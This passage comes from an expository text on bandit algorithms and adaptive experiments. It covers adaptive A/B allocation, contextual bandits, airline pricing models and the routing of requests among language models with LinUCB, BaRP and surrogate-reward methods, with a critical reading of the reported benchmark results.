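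Adaptive allocation also does little to make the estimates more precise when the rewards of all models are about equally variable. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, compare an equal split of $N$ requests among $K$ models with the split that minimizes the total squared error of the estimated means. The errors are

$$\frac{K}{N}\sum_i\sigma_i^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i\Big)^2,$$

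where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of model $i$'s rewards. For A and B, the best split reduces the error by only 0.05%. If one model's rewards had three times the standard deviation of the other's, as might happen with revenue per user, the reduction would be 20%. Lin and colleagues prove that an adaptive test can achieve part of this gain at modest sample sizes, after a short initial phase that measures the variances.

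Dropping models early is more useful when there are many candidates and some are poor. Suppose ten more challengers each have a click rate of 3.0%. In a fixed test, each would serve 30,400 requests and get 760 fewer clicks than B would. An elimination rule would remove most of them after 2,000 or 3,000 requests each, avoiding about 90% of the loss, and give their traffic to the remaining models. This works only if outcomes arrive within days and the difference between models doesn't reverse during the week.

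Lin and colleagues report that many companies still regard adaptive tests as impractical and rely on equal splits, partly because data scientists worry about bias. Netflix, however, used adaptive allocation to test prepaid cards with about 125,000 visitors over two months. For a campaign that ends with the test, such as Meta's promotional emails, avoiding lost reward during the test may be enough reason to use adaptive allocation.

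*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes using data from past A/B tests to predict whether an adaptive design would have earned more. A team that is unsure whether to use one can replay its records day by day to see whether Thompson sampling, with its usual overnight updates, would have ended up favouring the wrong model.

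## Choosing a different model for each request

The methods described so far select one model to serve every request. But the model with the highest average reward may be worse than another on some kinds of request. A team that keeps both in production can send each request to the model that suits it better, which engineers call routing.

Suppose that half of the requests to recommenders A and B come from phones and half from computers. A's overall click rate of 5.0% and B's of 5.5% could hide a strong contrast between devices or a weak one:

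| | A, phones | B, phones | A, computers | B, computers | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong contrast | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Weak contrast | 5.1% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 5.55% |

B has the higher overall click rate in both situations, so the team has to compare the models separately on each device to find out whether A is better on phones. Suppose B now serves everyone and the team gives A 10,000 requests on each device. With the strong contrast, A gets 100 more clicks than B would have on phones and 200 fewer on computers, so the experiment loses 100 clicks. The router then raises the overall click rate by half a percentage point, which recovers the loss within 20,000 requests.

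With the weak contrast, the experiment also loses a net 100 clicks (10 gained on phones and 110 lost on computers). 10,000 requests per model are too few to reliably detect a gap of 0.1 points, so the team would choose A for phones only about 63% of the time. The expected gain is about 0.03 points per request, so recovering the loss takes about 320,000 requests. If the team replaces both models before then, it would have done better to keep B for everyone.

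A company that has already run an evenly split A/B test can look for such contrasts in the existing data. In the test of 60,800 requests, each model served about 15,200 on each device, enough to detect a one-point gap on phones but not a 0.1-point gap. The company can also use the data to evaluate a router, by averaging the rewards on requests where the test assigned the model the router would have chosen. As when it picks the best of many candidates, it should design the router on one half of the data and evaluate it on the other.

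### The contextual bandit

A contextual bandit is a bandit problem in which the algorithm sees some information about each request, the context $x_t$, before it picks an arm $a_t$. As before, it observes only that arm's reward. If $\mu_a(x)$ is the mean reward of model $a$ on requests with context $x$, the regret is

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_a \mu_a(x_t) - \mu_{a_t}(x_t)\Big].$$

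Contextual regret is a stricter standard than ordinary regret because it compares the model served with the best model for each request. With the strong contrast, always serving B has no ordinary regret but a contextual regret of half a click per hundred requests. Low contextual regret alone therefore doesn't show whether routing was worth the effort. To judge that, a team has to compare the router's total reward with that of the best single model.

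### Three airline pricing models

In *Adaptive Model Selection Framework*, Shukla, Kolbeinsson and colleagues (2019) studied three models that set prices for airline extras such as bags and legroom. In an earlier live test, no model was best for every kind of customer, so they used Thompson sampling to divide customers among the models, with a purchase as the reward.

They tested this in an offline simulation based on about 16,000 past customer sessions. The simulator recorded a sale only if the real customer had bought and the new price was no higher than what they paid.

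| Method | Revenue per offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 1.41 | 1.71% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.33 | 1.58% |
| Random choice among the three | 0.93 | 1.00% |
| Naive Bayes alone | 0.84 | 0.93% |
| Naive Bayes with clustered features alone | 0.57 | 0.61% |

Shukla and colleagues emphasise that Thompson sampling earned 43% more per offer than random choice. But random choice earns about the average of the three models, so adding a terrible fourth model would have raised that percentage. The neural network alone earned 6% more than Thompson sampling, which had to use some customers to find out that the network was best.

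The algorithm also ignored the customer's context and learned one division of traffic for everybody, so it could not exploit the differences between customers that had motivated the study. The network's win is doubtful too, because its prices were the lowest on average and the simulation was biased towards low prices. In the simulation, customers who had refused an offer still refused at a lower price, and those who had bought refused any higher price.

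### Routing among language models

Companies that use language models have a strong reason to route requests between models, because prices vary widely and sending a question to an expensive model wastes money if a cheap one can answer it. The three models in *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) range in price from about 0.003 to 1.5 cents per request, a factor of roughly 530.

The offline data can also be much better than a recommender's logs, because a team can get full feedback by running every candidate on the same stored prompts and grading all the answers. In live use, calling every model would multiply the bill, so the team normally sees only one model's result per prompt. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) points out that complete data is expensive to collect and often has to be collected again when the team's prompts or models change. The grades also don't include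 live outcomes, such as whether a user accepted the answer.

### LinUCB and its warm start

Many of these routers use LinUCB, a contextual version of the UCB algorithm. It describes each request by a list of numbers $x$, called features, and assumes that model $a$'s expected reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta_a^\top x$. From the requests that model $a$ has served, with features $x_s$ and rewards $r_s$, it computes

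$$G_a = \lambda I + \sum_s x_s x_s^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_a = G_a^{-1}\sum_s r_s x_s.$$

This is ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a term $\lambda$ that pulls the weights towards zero when there is little data. LinUCB then picks the model with the highest value of

$$\hat\theta_a^\top x + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top G_a^{-1} x}.$$

The second term is UCB's exploration bonus, which here shrinks as the model serves more requests like this one. The constant $\alpha$ controls its size.

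If the features record only whether a prompt is about coding or maths, the bonus for a coding prompt is $\alpha/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$, where $n$ is the number of coding prompts the model has served. With $\alpha = \lambda = 1$, a model with an estimated reward of 0.80 after 99 coding prompts scores $0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90$. A second model with an estimate of 0.65 after 8 coding prompts scores $0.65 + 0.33 = 0.98$, so it gets the next coding prompt. Practical routers use hundreds of features, many of them from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A reward on one prompt then also changes the estimates for prompts with similar wording or meaning.

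For a warm start, the team fits the same regression to its offline data, where every model has a reward for every prompt. If thousands of offline rewards each count as much as a live one, the bonus almost vanishes and the router reacts slowly when live conditions differ from the offline data. Taberner-Miller therefore scales the offline data down to the weight of 1,164 requests and multiplies the weight of all past evidence by 0.997 with each new request. With these settings, the live data has as much weight as the offline data after about 500 requests.

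### OrcaRouter on 8,400 prompts

In *OrcaRouter*, Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a LinUCB router sold by their company, Continuum AI. The router uses 424 features to choose among ten language models. In May 2026 they submitted it to RouterArena, a public benchmark of 8,400 prompts whose score combines accuracy and cost, with most of the weight on accuracy.

| Router | Score |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek-chat) | 70.3 |
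| Four cold-started bandit algorithms | 69.8 to 70.7 |
| Submitted router, with a warm start | 72.1 |
| Best router fitted to the test prompts themselves | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice for every prompt | 80.7 |

The cold-started algorithms learned from prompts in another benchmark and received only the chosen model's reward. Two of the four scored below DeepSeek-chat, probably partly because they had too little data. If the 5,000 training prompts were split evenly, each model would get about 500 rewards per pass from which to estimate 424 weights. The submitted router began with complete results for all ten models on a separate set of prompts. Its advantage therefore comes from both the additional data and the warm start itself, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

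The submitted router closed about 17% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice of model for each prompt. No router could close the whole gap, because the perfect choice is made in hindsight and so also benefits from luck. If ten models each had an independent 70% chance of answering any prompt correctly, at least one would be right almost every time, but a router could not predict which one from the prompt.

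The higher score was also more expensive. The router answered 75.5% of prompts correctly for $1.00 per thousand, while DeepSeek-chat answered 70.3% correctly for $0.10. Each additional correct answer cost about 1.7 cents, which is trivial for legal advice but may be too much for a free chatbot. The router's choices were also somewhat unstable. When Bao and colleagues reworded the prompts, it switched models 16.7% of the time. Settling near-ties in favour of the model with the better average reduced this to 2.4%, but lowered the score by 0.86 points, almost half of the lead over DeepSeek-chat.

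Bao and colleagues froze the router during the test, so its score measures how well it handled new prompts using only its earlier training. Because the router wasn't learning live, the score includes no loss from exploration or benefit from feedback.

### Learning while serving

Taberner-Miller did let a router keep learning during a test, though on stored answers rather than live traffic. The test had 1,824 prompts and three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Another language model had graded every answer between 0 and 1. With no limit on spending, the average rewards were:

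| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.883 |
| Router with a cold start | 0.916 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro alone | 0.932 |
| Router with a warm start | 0.933 |
| Perfect choice | 0.963 |

Like the recommender with the weak contrast, the cold-started router lost more by exploring than it gained by routing. The warm start removed most of that loss, but the router then only matched Gemini.

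The case for this router therefore depends on cost. At a budget of 0.023 cents per request, it achieved 92% of Gemini's quality for 2% of Gemini's cost by sending 56% of prompts to Llama and 44% to Mistral. Most of the saving came from having cheaper models available, and very little from matching models to prompts. Assigning prompts to those two models at random in the same proportions would have given an average reward of about 0.85, compared with the router's 0.86, and Mistral alone achieved 99% of Gemini's quality for 3.5% of its cost.

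Live learning is more useful when a new model arrives without offline results. Taberner-Miller added a fourth model, sent it 20 compulsory requests and then let the router choose. The router adopted a good, cheap model within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, and rejected a bad one every time.

### Learning routes from partial feedback

In October 2025, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, proposed a router called BaRP that doesn't need complete offline results. A neural network reads the prompt, along with the operator's preferred balance between quality and cost, and assigns each model a probability. The router draws a model at random from these probabilities and receives the reward

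$$r = w_q\,q - w_c \min(c/\tau,\,1),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $c$ its cost, $\tau$ a scaling constant, and $w_q$ and $w_c$ the operator's weights. Training makes a choice more likely if it earned more than the average. The operator can change the weights later without retraining the router.

Wei and colleagues trained and tested the router on stored answers to five kinds of task. It averaged 73.6%, compared with 70.9% for the largest model and 63.7% and 65.4% for two routers trained on complete data. The lead over the largest model comes from one task, Natural Questions, which contains real queries from Google users. The router scored 43.0% on it and the largest model 29.2%. On the other four tasks, the largest model was an early version of GPT-4, which averaged 81.3% against the router's 81.2%. Natural Questions had a different set of six models, and Wei and colleagues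 don't report how each of them performed alone. A smaller model may have done better than the largest on that task, so the result doesn't show that the router beat the best single model.

Training also gave the router more feedback than a live system would get, since a live system usually has one attempt at each prompt. The router saw only one model's result each time it processed a prompt, but it went through the training data 100 times. By choosing different models on different passes, it could learn how several of them had answered the same prompt.

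In the same study, LinUCB scored 61.7% and BaRP 74.3% with quality and cost weighted equally. A version of BaRP with a linear final layer scored 74.0%, so the more complex final layer in the full version explains almost none of the difference. Wei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a linear method is too simple for routing. BaRP's choices also cost about 60% more than LinUCB's. A later comparison by a rival group found the two methods roughly equal, with BaRP ahead in five of nine settings and LinUCB in four.

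### Stand-in rewards for models not called

That comparison appears in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, July 2026), which uses offline data to fill in some of a router's unobserved live rewards. After the router has called one model and observed its accuracy, a predictor trained offline estimates how much better or worse other models would have done on the same prompt. If the called model was right (accuracy 1) and another is predicted to be 0.2 less accurate, the other model gets a stand-in accuracy of 0.8. Subtracting a predicted cost gives its stand-in reward.

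They built two routers based on this idea. The pooled version estimates a constant error for each model's stand-in rewards, subtracts it, and trains one reward model on the real and stand-in rewards together. The separate version runs the pooled learner alongside one that uses only real rewards, and shifts weight towards whichever seems to be doing better.

Sridhar and colleagues tested both on three benchmarks with 11 to 18 language models each and averaged the results over ten runs. The reward was accuracy minus $\rho$ times the cost in dollars, so $\rho = 100$ values a correct answer at one cent. The table gives results for $\rho$ up to 300, the range where accuracy matters most. The figures for the best single model are rough calculations from the paper's average accuracies and costs, with the best model chosen in hindsight for each value of $\rho$.

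| Method | Open LLM Leaderboard | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.64 to 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.77 |
| LinUCB | 0.488 | 0.628 | 0.758 |
| BaRP | 0.482 | 0.635 | 0.738 |
| Stand-ins, pooled | 0.505 | 0.635 | 0.723 |
| Stand-ins, separate | 0.533 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| LinUCB with every model's real reward | 0.563 | 0.684 | 0.796 |

The separate version closed 85% of the gap between LinUCB with ordinary feedback and LinUCB with full feedback on RouterBench, 60% on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 36% on SPROUT. It also beat the best single model on the first two benchmarks and roughly matched it on SPROUT. This is stronger evidence for routing than the other studies provide. However, the predictor had learned from offline results, while LinUCB apparently started without them. A fairer comparison would have included a LinUCB router warm-started from the same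 results.

The separate version used stand-ins only for models that the predictor expected to differ unusually strongly from the called one. When it used stand-ins for every model instead, its reward on RouterBench fell from 0.675 to 0.643.

### When the stand-ins are wrong

Sridhar and colleagues tested how much errors in the stand-ins matter by corrupting them on RouterBench. They lowered the stand-in rewards of the better half of the models, raised those of the worse half and added random noise. The strongest corruption shifted the rewards by 0.2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the average regret per request, again for $\rho$ up to 300.

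| Method | No added corruption | Strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, which uses no stand-ins | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| Stand-ins, pooled | 0.254 | 0.276 |
| Stand-ins, separate | 0.214 | 0.246 |

The pooled version fell behind LinUCB, while the separate version stayed ahead, but its lead shrank by two thirds. When cost mattered more, the pooled version was worse than LinUCB even without added corruption.

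The theory doesn't predict this failure. With $K$ models, $d$ features and $m$ stand-ins per request, the regret guarantee for the pooled version is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{dKT}{m+1}} + \varepsilon K\sqrt{\frac{T}{m+1}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the random error of a stand-in. Without stand-ins, the usual guarantee is of order $\sqrt{dKT}$. With the 128 features and 11 models used on RouterBench, the pooled guarantee is the smaller of the two for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The formula assumes, however, that each model's stand-ins have one constant error plus noise that averages out.

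Real errors also depend on the prompt. Sridhar and colleagues found that a simple regression on the prompt's features predicted the stand-ins' errors 5% to 13% better than a constant for each model. Suppose the predictor overrates a model by 0.2 on maths and underrates it by 0.2 on history. If the two subjects are equally common, the model's average error is zero, so subtracting that average changes nothing and the router keeps sending maths questions to the wrong model.

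If the error can vary arbitrarily with the prompt, you can't tell from stand-in rewards alone whether a model is good at maths or just overrated there. Biased logs with no bound on the bias pose the same problem, and only real rewards can solve it. The separate version is safer because one of its learners uses only real rewards. But the algorithm judges the other learner partly by stand-in rewards, so it may be slow to detect that they are wrong. Sridhar and colleagues suggest estimating a separate correction for each category of prompt. That would fix the maths and history example, but not errors that vary within a category.
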